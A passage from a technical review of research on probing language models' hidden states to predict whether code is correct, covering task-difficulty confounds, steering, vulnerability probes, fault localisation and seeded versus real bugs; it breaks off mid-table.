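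Klassert also trained probes on the sequence of states across the code, but these did not consistently improve performance. Probes could transfer between benchmarks and kinds of task, though they often performed worse.

### Hard tasks and faulty programs

A probe's score for program $i$ on task $t$ can be split into two parts:

$$s_{t,i} = u_t + w_{t,i}$$

The first part, $u_t$, is the average score for programs on that task. The second, $w_{t,i}$, is how far this program's score lies above or below that average. A pooled AUC depends on both parts, while choosing the best of several programs for one task depends only on the second.

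The results from Di Cicco and Klassert described so far pool tasks, as do the accuracies for OPENIA and AutoProbe. Keeping test tasks out of training stops a probe from memorising particular tasks, but it does not solve the problem with pooling, because the probe can still learn what hard tasks have in common.

Some of OPENIA's results fit this explanation. Bui and colleagues had the models rate the difficulty of the HumanEval tasks, and OPENIA did better on easy and hard tasks than on medium ones. Its F1 score on easy tasks was 0.75, which was 25% higher than on medium tasks. Bui and colleagues suggest that the hidden states reflect the model's confidence, which is less clear-cut on medium tasks. A probe that detected only difficulty would show the same pattern, since most programs for easy tasks pass and most for hard tasks fail.

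The same issue affects the test of OPENIA's transfer between programming languages. Bui and colleagues trained it on DeepSeek-Coder's solutions in all but one language and tested it on the remaining one. The F1 score ranged from 0.64 for shell scripts to 0.88 for TypeScript. But the solutions came from a multilingual version of HumanEval, which has the same tasks in each language, so OPENIA could have learned from the other languages which tasks DeepSeek-Coder usually fails.

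Bui and colleagues had three models write several programs for each task and kept the one OPENIA scored highest. This raised the share of tasks solved by 1 to 6 percentage points, an average relative gain of about 7%. On held-out tasks, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B went from 63% to 67% and CodeLlama 7B from 51% to 57%. OPENIA must therefore detect something beyond the difficulty of the task.

The gains were smaller on HumanEval after training on MBPP, at one or two points. One of these results is hard to interpret because CodeLlama 7B starts from 60% in this test, while only 39% of its HumanEval programs pass in the main dataset.

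*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test on six diffusion language models, which fill in a masked program over several passes. Miglani and colleagues kept only tasks with both passing and failing attempts, and compared each attempt only with others at the same task. They used the mean-difference direction and averaged the hidden states over the response. Each model's best AUC was between about 0.68 and 0.82. These figures are probably a little high, because in some experiments Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the same scores they reported.

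They also tested whether the probe relied on style. They made small changes to programs, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and compared versions that passed with versions that failed. The AUC for DiffuCoder-7B was 0.670 on 392 altered programs for MBPP+ tasks and 0.692 on 334 for HumanEval+, benchmarks that add tests to the original MBPP and HumanEval. In an earlier test on altered versions of the model's own code, the AUC was 0.774. The passing and failing versions differed too little for broad differences in style to explain these results.

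For comparison with ordinary language models, Miglani and colleagues applied the same kind of probe to Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right. On 448 attempts at 56 tasks, the probe's AUC was 0.677, far below the 0.90 that Klassert found for Qwen3-Coder when pooling tasks. The gap is in the direction one would expect from the effect of task difficulty, but it does not measure that effect because the models, benchmarks and probes also differ.

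The model's own probabilities ranked the attempts about as well as the probes did. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the log probability of the program reached an AUC of 0.703, slightly above the probe. For DiffuCoder, the probe reached 0.842, and a score based on token entropy, the model's uncertainty about each token, reached 0.838. The DiffuCoder comparison covers only 95 attempts at 19 tasks. Even so, a probe on the model's own code may mostly detect how confident the model was in what it wrote. In code by another author, low probability may instead reflect an unfamiliar style.

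Locating a fault within a program would be stronger evidence, because the difficulty of the task is the same for every line. Klassert had another model repair failed programs with as few changes as possible and labelled the changed lines as faulty. In the best setting, at least one of the three lines a probe ranked most suspicious was labelled faulty in 81% of programs. Three lines chosen at random would also include a faulty one fairly often, because the label applied to 42% of lines in the failed programs for Qwen3-Coder and 17% for GPT-OSS-20B.

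Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues also rank a model's samples, but they use a direction fitted on code supplied to the model, so their experiment tests whether that direction transfers to code the model writes itself.

### Changing the hidden states

If a model relies on the correctness direction when it writes, steering (adding that direction to its hidden states) might produce better programs.

Miglani and colleagues tried this with DiffuCoder and found no reliable improvement:

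| Direction added | Share of programs that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Random directions (average of ten) | 42.9% |
| Towards passing programs | 38.8% |
| Towards failing programs | 29.8% |

A second experiment on 30 tasks gave a similar result. The model solved 15 tasks unmodified, 14 when pushed towards passing programs, and 5 when pushed towards failing ones. It also solved 15 when the push towards passing programs was applied only to the parts of the program that were still masked.

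The direction does seem to have some connection to how the model writes, because steering towards failure did much more harm than steering in a random direction. The harm went beyond broken syntax, since among the programs that still compiled, 5 of 16 passed, compared with 15 of 26 without steering.

Miglani and colleagues suggest that a single correctness direction may be too general to repair code. One program may need a different boundary and another a different algorithm, but both have the same label. The faulty loop for HumanEval/121 should start at position 0 instead of 1, and a general shift towards "correct" doesn't specify that edit. Alternatively, later layers may undo the shift.

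They also added random noise to DiffuCoder's hidden states. The probe's AUC fell while the share of passing programs stayed fairly stable, so the probe may depend on details that the model doesn't need to write passing programs.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions chosen from a much larger set. Some of these directions predicted incorrect code well. Steering fixed some faulty programs but broke some correct ones, so Tahimic and Cheng propose steering only when a predictor signals a likely error.

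*CodeCircuit* (2026) builds a graph for each line of code showing how parts of the model's computation influence one another, and uses the graph's structure to predict correctness in Python, C++ and Java. It also reports that targeted changes to the computation can correct some errors, which fits the idea that a repair has to address the particular fault.

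## Probes on code written by people or other models

With supplied code, researchers can give a model several programs for the same task, so differences in task difficulty can't explain a probe's success. But the correct and incorrect programs often come from different sources, so a probe may detect the source instead of the faults.

### Choosing among four programs

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, who presented their study at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026, built a multiple-choice test. Each task includes the reference solution and three failed attempts by other models. They report selection accuracy, the share of tasks in which the reference solution scores highest.

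The four probed models, Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama and OpenCoder, have 7 to 8 billion parameters. The failed attempts came from other models. For BigCodeBench, these were Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only one answer per model was available for each task, so the test includes just the 457 of 1,140 tasks that all three models failed. For HumanEval, three much smaller models wrote ten programs each per task, and 151 of the 164 tasks had at least three failures.

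The experiment had three steps:

1. **Fitting.** On 10% of the tasks, they paired the reference solution with one failed attempt chosen at random. They read the last token's hidden state under the neutral prompt and used PCA on the differences within pairs to find one direction per layer.
2. **Choosing a layer.** On another 10%, they found the layer whose direction most often scored the reference solution above the failed attempt.
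3. **Testing.** On the remaining 80%, they put each of the four programs into its own concept prompt and projected the last token's state onto the chosen direction.

They repeated this over ten splits of the tasks. Each program has its own prompt, so the model never processes the four together.

One baseline selects the program with the highest likelihood per token, or equivalently the lowest perplexity. The other two use stated confidence. In one, the model rates the program's correctness on a seven-step scale from "Very low" to "Very high". In the other, it classifies the program as correct or incorrect, and the score is the probability it assigns to "True". The table shows the percentage of times each method selected the reference solution, with the rating-scale result before the slash and the true/false result after it.

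| Model | BigCodeBench: likelihood | BigCodeBench: stated | BigCodeBench: probe | HumanEval: likelihood | HumanEval: stated | HumanEval: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 5.7 | 28.9 / 23.7 | 51.1 | 21.3 | 40.6 / 15.3 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.0 | 38.0 / 41.1 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 7.0 / 6.7 | 60.7 |
| CodeLlama | 4.8 | 24.7 / 23.7 | 50.3 | 21.3 | 28.9 / 26.5 | 41.4 |
| OpenCoder | 6.4 | 24.5 / 27.3 | 56.3 | 36.5 | 31.0 / 9.9 | 44.0 |

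Random selection scored 27.5% on BigCodeBench and 30.6% on HumanEval, partly by luck, since its expected score is 25% on both. The probe was more accurate than every baseline for every model on both benchmarks, and each difference was statistically significant.

The accuracy also depends on choosing a good layer, which is difficult with so little data. On HumanEval, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues had only 15 pairs for this step, so a single pair changes a layer's validation accuracy by almost 7 percentage points. OpenCoder scored 44.0% with the layer they chose and 56.5% with the layer that did best on the test tasks. For most of the other models and benchmarks, the gap was under 7 points.

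### Why likelihood does worse than guessing

On BigCodeBench, likelihood selected the reference solution for only 5 to 6% of tasks, while random choice would select it for about 25%. Likelihood is therefore informative, but in the wrong direction, because at least one failed attempt was more probable than the reference in about 95% of tasks.

The choice of tasks probably contributes to this. The BigCodeBench test includes only tasks that three strong models had failed, and on such tasks the solution a language model is most likely to write is often wrong. The failed attempts may also resemble the probed model's own code more than the reference solution does. On HumanEval, a task needed only three failures among 30 attempts to be included, and likelihood scored much closer to chance.

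A rule that selected the least probable program might therefore work well on BigCodeBench. As a rough model, suppose the four likelihood scores are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and their averages are equal except for the reference solution's, which is lower. If the reference has the highest likelihood in 5% of tasks, its average must be about 1.2 standard deviations below the others. It would then have the lowest likelihood in about 60% of tasks, more often than the probe selected it.

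The probe's large lead over likelihood on BigCodeBench is therefore weak evidence that hidden states contain something token probabilities do not. A better comparison would include the reversed rule as a baseline. The HumanEval results are more convincing because likelihood was close to chance there, so reversing it would help much less.

The low likelihoods make memorisation a less plausible explanation, because models that had memorised BigCodeBench's published solutions should have assigned them high probability.

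### How the result depends on the setup

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues also fitted directions on pairs from outside the two benchmarks. One source was MBPP+, with failed attempts from GPT-4, and the other was a set of 20 synthetic tasks for which Llama-3.2-11B had written both a correct and an incorrect program. On BigCodeBench, the MBPP+ directions scored between 26 and 48%, and the synthetic ones between 12 and 33%. Results from the synthetic pairs were erratic. For Qwen2.5-Coder, they were 12% on BigCodeBench but 63% on HumanEval, which was the model's best result on HumanEval.

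In the August 2026 follow-up, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues tested 576 combinations of construction method, token position, prompt wording, fitting data, benchmark and model. They added a third kind of prompt that tells the model to write a correct or an incorrect implementation and then shows a matching program. They used this prompt only for fitting, because its instruction reveals the label.

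The mean difference generally worked better than PCA on both benchmarks. No other choice was consistently better. With mean-difference directions and neutral prompts, the best token position depended on the benchmark:

| Position | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Response average | 71–77% | 50–64% |
| Last token | 48–54% | 65–75% |

The follow-up's best results are far above the first study's 41 to 61%, so those earlier figures understate how well a linear direction can do on this test. However, the first study's combination of choices scored 40 to 43% on BigCodeBench in the follow-up, down from 50 to 56%. The drop may be because the first study joined the task and code as plain text, while the follow-up used the models' chat format for neutral prompts.

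Prompt wording also had a large effect. Mean-difference directions fitted with concept prompts and read at the last token had 63 to 69% accuracy on BigCodeBench when the test also used concept prompts, but 37 to 55% when it used neutral prompts.

To compare the choices, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in accuracy each one accounts for. For a single factor, this share is

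$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar y_g - \bar y)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the accuracy of one combination, $\bar y$ is the overall mean, and $\bar y_g$ is the mean of the $n_g$ combinations that share one setting, such as MBPP+ as the fitting data. Grouped into three broad categories, the shares were:

| What varied | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting data | 75% | 18% |
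| Construction method, position and prompts | 16% | 42% |
| Model | 9% | 40% |

These shares depend on which options were compared. On BigCodeBench, average accuracy was 52% for directions fitted on the same benchmark, 35% for those fitted on MBPP+ and 22% for those fitted on the synthetic pairs. Without the synthetic pairs in the sweep, the share for fitting data would probably be smaller. On HumanEval, the averages were much closer, at 50%, 43% and 42%.

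The best results on BigCodeBench may rely on features specific to that benchmark. When the direction came from MBPP+, the combination that had scored 71 to 77% scored only 36% for Mistral and 41% for CodeLlama and OpenCoder. MBPP+ also pairs reference solutions with a model's failed attempts, so a general difference between the two can't account for most of the original accuracy.

The same model wrote both programs in each synthetic pair, so a direction fitted on these pairs cannot have learned to separate human from model code. Yet with the mean difference, neutral prompts and the last token, such directions selected HumanEval's reference solution in 60 to 71% of tasks across all four models, not far below the 65 to 75% for directions fitted on HumanEval itself. On BigCodeBench, the same combination scored 23 to 32%, about chance.

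This suggests that, at least for HumanEval's short tasks, the models' hidden states contain a correctness signal that does not depend on a difference in authors. The evidence is limited, though, because the synthetic set is very small and many other combinations did much worse. Llama-3.2-11B also wrote the incorrect programs on request, so their faults may be more obvious than those in genuine failed attempts.

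### Vulnerabilities in published software

Bugs in published software are a different test because the people who wrote and released the code missed them. They can also be harder to detect than artificial bugs. *Detecting Argument-Swap Bugs Using Context-Enhanced Code Representations* (2026) tested two classifiers on 55 real bugs in which a function received its arguments in the wrong order, and both classifiers did worse than on artificial examples.

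The probe studies in this area concentrate on vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. A vulnerable function may pass all its ordinary tests, so a probe that detects vulnerabilities measures a different property from one that predicts whether code passes its tests.

Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, trained a separate linear probe for each of nine types of weakness in SVEN, a dataset of functions from before and after a security fix. Each probe used the last token's hidden state and was trained on about 50 to 150 examples. The probes were more accurate than prompting the same models with four labelled examples and a description of the weakness, which often did no better than guessing.

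They then used the same pairs to change how a model writes. For weakness type $j$, the simplest correction vector $\Delta_j$ is the mean difference between secure and vulnerable functions. At each new token, the method updates the state $s$ only when the corresponding probe detects a risk:

$$s \leftarrow s + \alpha(t)\,\Delta_j$$

The factor $\alpha(t)$ shrinks as the program gets longer, so that the corrections do not build up. Yu and colleagues report that the method raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's security ratio by 8.9% and its HumanEval pass rate by 2.1%. Directions learned from supplied code can therefore affect code the model writes itself. Miglani and colleagues saw no such improvement when they steered DiffuCoder with one general correctness direction. The two studies differ in many ways, but Yu and colleagues' change is more targeted because it uses a separate correction for each weakness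 and applies it only when a probe detects a risk.

A harder test is whether a probe can detect types of weakness it was not trained on. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on SVEN's Python functions, which cover four types of weakness: unsafe file paths, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. Wiryadi then tested them on real vulnerabilities from another dataset, PatchEval, excluding any that involved those four types. No project appeared in both the training and test data.

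For 147 of the vulnerabilities, the fix changed a single function. The probe scored the versions before and after the fix separately, and was right if the vulnerable version had the higher risk score. Wiryadi compared this with asking the same model whether each function was vulnerable, using a prompt with no examples, one with a few examples, and one that let the model reason before answering. The last column shows the best result from the three prompts when scored by the probability of "yes" compared with "no".

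| Model | Probe | 95% interval | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2% | 52.8–68.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2% | 57.8–73.7% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8% | 52.7–68.5% | 44.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9% | 58.6–74.3% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.4% | 55.2–70.9% | 56.2% |

All five probes did better than chance, but their advantage over good prompting is less certain. When the models could reason first, the probe's lead was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder.

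The models' written answers were much less useful than their probabilities. In 72 to 97% of cases, a model gave the same answer for both versions of a function, so its answers could not rank them. The probability it gives to "yes" can still differ slightly between the two. Comparing a probe with written answers therefore gives the probe a large advantage just because its score is continuous.

These pairs avoid some of the problems in the four-choice test. Both versions do the same job in the same project, so neither task difficulty nor broad differences between human and model code can explain the result. But a security fix often adds a check, which may make the fixed version longer, so it would be useful to test how well function length alone ranks the pairs. Ranking a function against its own fix is also easier than judging new code, since a reviewer normally has only one version. Wiryadi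 notes that the probes would still need a reliable threshold before anyone could use them to review new code.

### Finding the faulty lines

*Where's the Bug?* (2025) presents a probe that can indicate which lines of code are faulty, whereas a score for a whole function leaves the programmer to find them. The probe learns only from labels saying whether a piece of code contains a bug. Across eight benchmarks, the line it ranked most suspicious was faulty 34.6% more often on average than the line ranked first by earlier methods.

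*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) estimates the probability that each token or line of a program needs to change. Its probes use the hidden states of two smaller open models, Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B and 7B, as those models read programs written by GPT-4o, whose own hidden states are not public.

To create the labels, the researchers had GPT-4o write one program for each of 1,775 tasks from HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench and RepoCod, which takes its tasks from popular GitHub projects. 46% of the programs passed their tests. The researchers then asked two stronger models to repair each failed program with as few changes as possible, and chose the smallest repair that passed the tests. If neither model succeeded, they compared the program with the reference solution, if there was one. In one HumanEval+ program, the only token that needed to change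 was `>=`.

A token counts as correct if the repair keeps it and inserts nothing directly before it. A line counts as correct if all its tokens do. These labels are based on one possible repair, so they may miss other places where a programmer could fix the same fault. Gros and Devanbu dropped 407 failed programs for which they had no repair, almost all from LiveCodeBench, so the hardest tasks are underrepresented.

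The probe takes hidden states from the reader model's middle layer and reduces each one to 32 numbers. To score a line, it takes the maximum of each number across the line's tokens and passes these 32 maximums to a logistic regression. The same probe can score a token, a line or a whole program.

Gros and Devanbu wanted calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the lines given an 80% chance of being correct should be correct. One of their measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the repair keeps the token or line and 0 otherwise. The skill score compares this with always predicting the overall share of correct items, $r$:

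$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2, \qquad \text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{r(1-r)}$$

A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting $r$, and a negative score is worse than that. They also report the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by their predicted probability and averages the gap between the predicted and actual share of correct items in each group. This error can be close to zero for a method that gives every line the same probability, so it means little without the skill score.

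The table shows the results for lines in GPT-4o's programs. The skill scores and calibration errors were calculated after rescaling, an adjustment that fits two numbers to labelled data.

| Method | AUC | Skill score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's token probabilities | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Agreement between several samples | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Stated confidence for each line | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
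| Probe on the 0.5B reader | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Probe on the 7B reader | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The probes were fairly well calibrated without rescaling, with errors of 0.05 and 0.10. Predicting individual tokens was harder, and the skill scores fell to 0.14 and 0.17. A model far smaller than GPT-4o can therefore help find faults in GPT-4o's code without access to the larger model's hidden states.

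Some of this skill may come from recognising which benchmark each program belongs to. According to the published counts, about 2% of the tokens in GPT-4o's HumanEval+ programs needed to change, compared with about 49% in RepoCod. A method that knew only the benchmark would reach a token-level skill score of about 0.06, nearly half the 0.5B reader's score.

The probes did much worse when Gros and Devanbu trained them on three benchmarks and tested them on the fourth. They ran the same test on code written by Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which allows a comparison between a model reading its own code and the same model reading GPT-4o's. The table gives rescaled skill scores for lines:

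| Held-out benchmark | GPT-4o's code, 0.5B reader | GPT-4o's code, 7B reader | Qwen 7B's code, 0.5B reader | Qwen 7B's code, 7B reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| MBPP+ | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| RepoCod | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The 7B reader did clearly better than the 0.5B reader on the 7B model's own code for HumanEval+ and MBPP+, but it did no better on GPT-4o's code for any benchmark. If the 7B model were simply a better reader, it should have had an advantage on both sets of code, so its hidden states may be more informative about its own programs.

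The evidence for this pattern is far from conclusive, however. The pattern disappears on LiveCodeBench and reverses on RepoCod, and GPT-4o's HumanEval+ data contain only 24 faulty programs. It is also absent when the probes are trained on all four benchmarks. In that test, moving from the 0.5B to the 7B reader raised the skill score by 0.03 on GPT-4o's code and by 0.02 on the 7B model's own code.

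## Seeded bugs compared with independent failed attempts

A reference solution and a failed attempt differ in much more than the bug. Researchers can remove the other differences by seeding a bug, which means making one small automatic edit that breaks a correct program. The two versions then share an author, a style and almost all their tokens. Miglani and colleagues did something similar for diffusion models when they replaced operators such as `<` with `<=`.

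For HumanEval/121, changing one `==` in the reference solution to `!=` is enough:

```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum([value for position, value in enumerate(lst)
                if position % 2 != 0    # seeded bug: odd position
                and value % 2 == 1])    # odd value
```

This version adds the odd values at odd positions, as the faulty loop does. A direction fitted on this program and the reference can't reflect the difference between a loop and a single expression. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues expected such pairs to give a better correctness direction than pairs with failed attempts, and tested this in their August 2026 study.

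### Building the pairs

They started from the reference solutions in BigCodeBench and HumanEval and applied 20 kinds of edit, which fall into three groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic and comparison | `a + b` becomes `a - b`; `a == b` becomes `a != b` |
| Variables and constants | `x = 5` becomes `x = 6`; `return x` becomes `return 0` |
| Control flow and logic | A statement disappears; `if a:` becomes `if True:` |

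The editing software infers the type of each value, so it can avoid edits that would just crash the program, such as subtracting one string from another. It found possible edits for 1,135 BigCodeBench tasks and 143 HumanEval tasks. The most common edit in BigCodeBench was deleting a statement (about 31%), while in HumanEval it was changing a constant (about 27%).

Some edits leave a program's behaviour unchanged, so Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues ran every edited program and kept only those that failed the benchmark's tests. This left 27,928 seeded bugs for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

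They also wanted to know whether a direction would depend on surface features such as variable names or length, so they had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rewrite the broken programs without changing their behavior. They then ran the tests again and kept a rewrite only if it failed in the same way as the original program. This left 9,585 rewrites covering 593 tasks for BigCodeBench, and 1,262 rewrites covering 66 tasks for HumanEval.

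### Good at spotting edits, worse at choosing solutions

The main results use the mean difference and average over the four probed models and all the token positions and prompts.

On seeded pairs from held-out tasks, the directions scored the reference above its broken copy 83.3% of the time for BigCodeBench and 71.6% for HumanEval. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues then applied the same directions to the benchmarks' four-choice test, where guessing would score 25%. The table gives selection accuracy, with the best layer's result in brackets.

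| Direction fitted on | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| References and failed attempts from the same benchmark | 56.7% (61.6%) | 52.8% (61.7%) |
| References and failed attempts from MBPP+ | 35.2% (49.2%) | 44.4% (57.7%) |
| Synthetic pairs | 21.5% (40.5%) | 42.6% (53.3%) |
| Seeded pairs from the same benchmark | 19.6% (36.8%) | 47.6% (57.3%) |
| Seeded pairs and rewrites from the same benchmark | 19.0% (36.7%) | 48.5% (57.9%) |
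| Seeded pairs from the other benchmark | 22.2% (38.9%) | 29.8% (43.1%) |

Directions fitted on seeded pairs did no better than guessing on BigCodeBench. On HumanEval, they came within about 5 percentage points of directions fitted on failed attempts at that benchmark's problems. The failed attempts came from models other than the four probed, so neither result shows how well these directions would work on a model's own code.

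The seeded-pair and four-choice percentages aren't directly comparable. Picking one program from four is harder than picking one from two. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every program, and that the four scores are independent. A direction with pairwise accuracy $P_2$ would then select the correct program from four with probability

$$P_4 = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z)\,\Big[\Phi\big(z + \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(P_2)\big)\Big]^3\,dz$$

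where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The next table compares this estimate with what each model achieved.

| Model | BigCodeBench: seeded pairs | BigCodeBench: expected from four | BigCodeBench: actual | HumanEval: seeded pairs | HumanEval: expected from four | HumanEval: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 81.2% | 63% | 17.5% | 63.0% | 38% | 39.3% |
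| Qwen2.5-Coder | 89.4% | 77% | 18.3% | 84.2% | 68% | 60.7% |
| CodeLlama | 78.2% | 58% | 20.1% | 64.2% | 40% | 37.8% |
| OpenCoder | 84.4% | 68% | 22.7% | 75.0% | 54% | 52.5% |

For three of the four models, the HumanEval directions ranked independent attempts about as well as they ranked seeded bugs, and for Qwen2.5-Coder they did only a little worse. This rough estimate suggests that most of the apparent drop on HumanEval comes from the harder test. On BigCodeBench, the signal that identifies seeded bugs is almost useless for ranking independent attempts.

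Using PCA, or fitting on every seeded bug instead of one per task, made little difference to accuracy, which stayed at 19 to 20% on BigCodeBench and 45 to 48% on HumanEval. Fitting on every bug did raise accuracy on held-out pairs, to 85.9% and 78.4%, so a shortage of training pairs doesn't explain the failure on BigCodeBench.

### Possible reasons for the BigCodeBench result

Part of the problem is the choice of layer, because the layer that best separates seeded pairs isn't necessarily the best for ranking independent programs. When Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues chose the layer using the benchmark's own failed attempts, accuracy on BigCodeBench rose from 19.6% to 32.9%. But even at the best layer, accuracy reached only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for directions fitted on failed attempts, so the direction itself must also be worse.

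Recognising a damaged copy of a solution may be a different task from judging an independent solution. A failed attempt may use the wrong algorithm or be based on a misreading of the request, even though every line looks reasonable. A seeded bug is in an otherwise correct program and may be inconsistent with the code around it. For example, deleting a statement can leave a variable without a value, and a probe could learn to detect this without comparing the program with the task.

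More specifically, a direction fitted on seeded pairs may partly treat surprising code as incorrect, because an arbitrary edit probably makes most programs less predictable. That would lower accuracy on BigCodeBench, where the reference solution was rarely the most probable of the four programs. It would do less harm on HumanEval, where choosing by likelihood was closer to chance. This would fit both the gap between the benchmarks and the four models' scores of slightly below 25% on BigCodeBench. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues did not test this explanation, but comparing each program's score with its surprisal would be a simple check.

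Another possible reason is that seeded pairs lack an authorship cue. This cue helps a direction when the training pairs and the test both compare reference solutions with failed attempts written by a model. The BigCodeBench results fit this explanation. The two sources whose pairs differ in authorship scored 56.7% and 35.2%, while the seeded and synthetic pairs, which have no such difference, scored about 20%. The HumanEval results do not fit it, because seeded pairs did better there than MBPP+ pairs.

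The rewrites also give reason to doubt that the missing cue was the main problem. A model rewrote only broken programs, so adding the rewrites made model style a sign of incorrect code again, yet accuracy on BigCodeBench fell from 19.6% to 19.0% instead of rising. The test isn't decisive, because a rewritten reference solution may keep much of its original structure and look quite unlike a program that a model wrote from scratch.

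The rewrites changed no model's accuracy on the four-choice tests by more than 3.4 percentage points. This small effect is also evidence against a strong dependence on variable names and similar details. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the rewrites, gained nothing from them.

### Seeded bugs may be too easy

The faults may also be unrealistic, since the editing software checks types but not whether a programmer or model would plausibly make the mistake. Older bug detectors had this problem. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, fine-tuned CuBERT, a small model of Python code, to find places where a program uses the wrong variable. The model was almost perfect on seeded bugs, but when they replaced the seeded bugs in the test set with real ones from GitHub, precision (the share of warnings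 that were right) fell by 7% and recall (the share of bugs found) fell by 56%. Both test sets contained the same type of bug, so matching the type was not enough to make the seeded bugs realistic.

They then added a large amount of correct code to reflect how rare bugs are in practice, and precision dropped to 3%. This second drop has a different cause. When almost all the code is correct, even a low rate of false alarms produces many wrong warnings.

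He et al. still used seeded bugs. They trained detectors first on about 150,000 of them for each type of bug, then on a smaller set of real bugs mixed with far more correct code. For wrong-variable bugs, this second set had 626 real bugs and 118,888 correct functions. Skipping either stage, or combining the two, gave worse results. Fitting a correctness probe in two stages might also help, though a single mean-difference direction can adapt much less than a whole network.

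Newer models still find seeded bugs easier to detect than real ones, at least in hardware code. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, asked 12 models to review designs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. On the same 42 designs, the models wrongly accepted 28 of 504 buggy programs written by language models, but only 9 of 504 with a single seeded edit. They rejected the correct versions at almost the same rate in both tests, 22% and 21%, so they weren't simply more inclined to reject code in one test. Mahmud suggests that seeded bugs are easier to catch because the edit changes one visible token, while a model's bug sits in code generated to look right. The study measures the models' stated verdicts, and a probe might not show the same difference.

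Whether a seeded bug counts as realistic also depends on the measure. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) compares seeded bugs with real ones by which tests they fail. One of its measures is the Ochiai coefficient, which for a seeded bug $m$ and a real bug $b$ is

$$O(m, b) = \frac{|F_m \cap F_b|}{\sqrt{|F_m|\,|F_b|}}$$

where $F_m$ and $F_b$ are the sets of tests that each one fails. A value of 1 means they fail exactly the same tests. The edited reference for HumanEval/121 and the model's faulty loop compute the same function, so their coefficient is 1. Yet the two programs share few tokens, and their hidden states could be very different. Seeded bugs could therefore be perfectly realistic by this measure and still be poor training data for a probe.

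### How bugs by models and people differ

More realistic seeding also requires a choice of whose mistakes to imitate. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared human code with code from ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive, but it more often contained unused constructs and leftover debugging code, and it had more high-risk vulnerabilities. The human code had more maintainability problems. Many of these defects would not make a program fail its tests, so the study covers a wider set of problems than a correctness probe's labels do.

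*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) examines 86,726 compilation and runtime errors by seven models in four programming languages, and finds that the pattern of errors varies considerably with the model and the language. The study excludes programs that run but return the wrong answer, like the loop for HumanEval/121.

Models' bugs also overlap substantially with human mistakes. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and missing edge cases the hardest bugs to diagnose. These bugs are also the most like developers' own errors. Some of the overlap may come from training data. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), models completed code at places where programmers had once made mistakes, and about 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical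 ones. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and CodeLlama, so the figure may not hold for current systems.

Simple edits may also produce the kinds of bug that models notice most easily. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had coding agents search 20 software projects for bugs and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers later fixed. Local errors, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for one kind of input, made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. Changing an operator can easily create a local error, but it is unlikely to reproduce the mistake of forgetting a whole class of inputs. These figures cover the bugs that agents find, and agents may write a different mix.

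### More realistic pairs

One way to get more natural bugs is to let a model make them by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to add features to existing projects and recorded a bug whenever its changes broke a test. They also asked the agent to introduce bugs on purpose and compared both sets with existing bug collections.

| Source of the bug | Average files changed | Share that Claude Sonnet 4 could fix |
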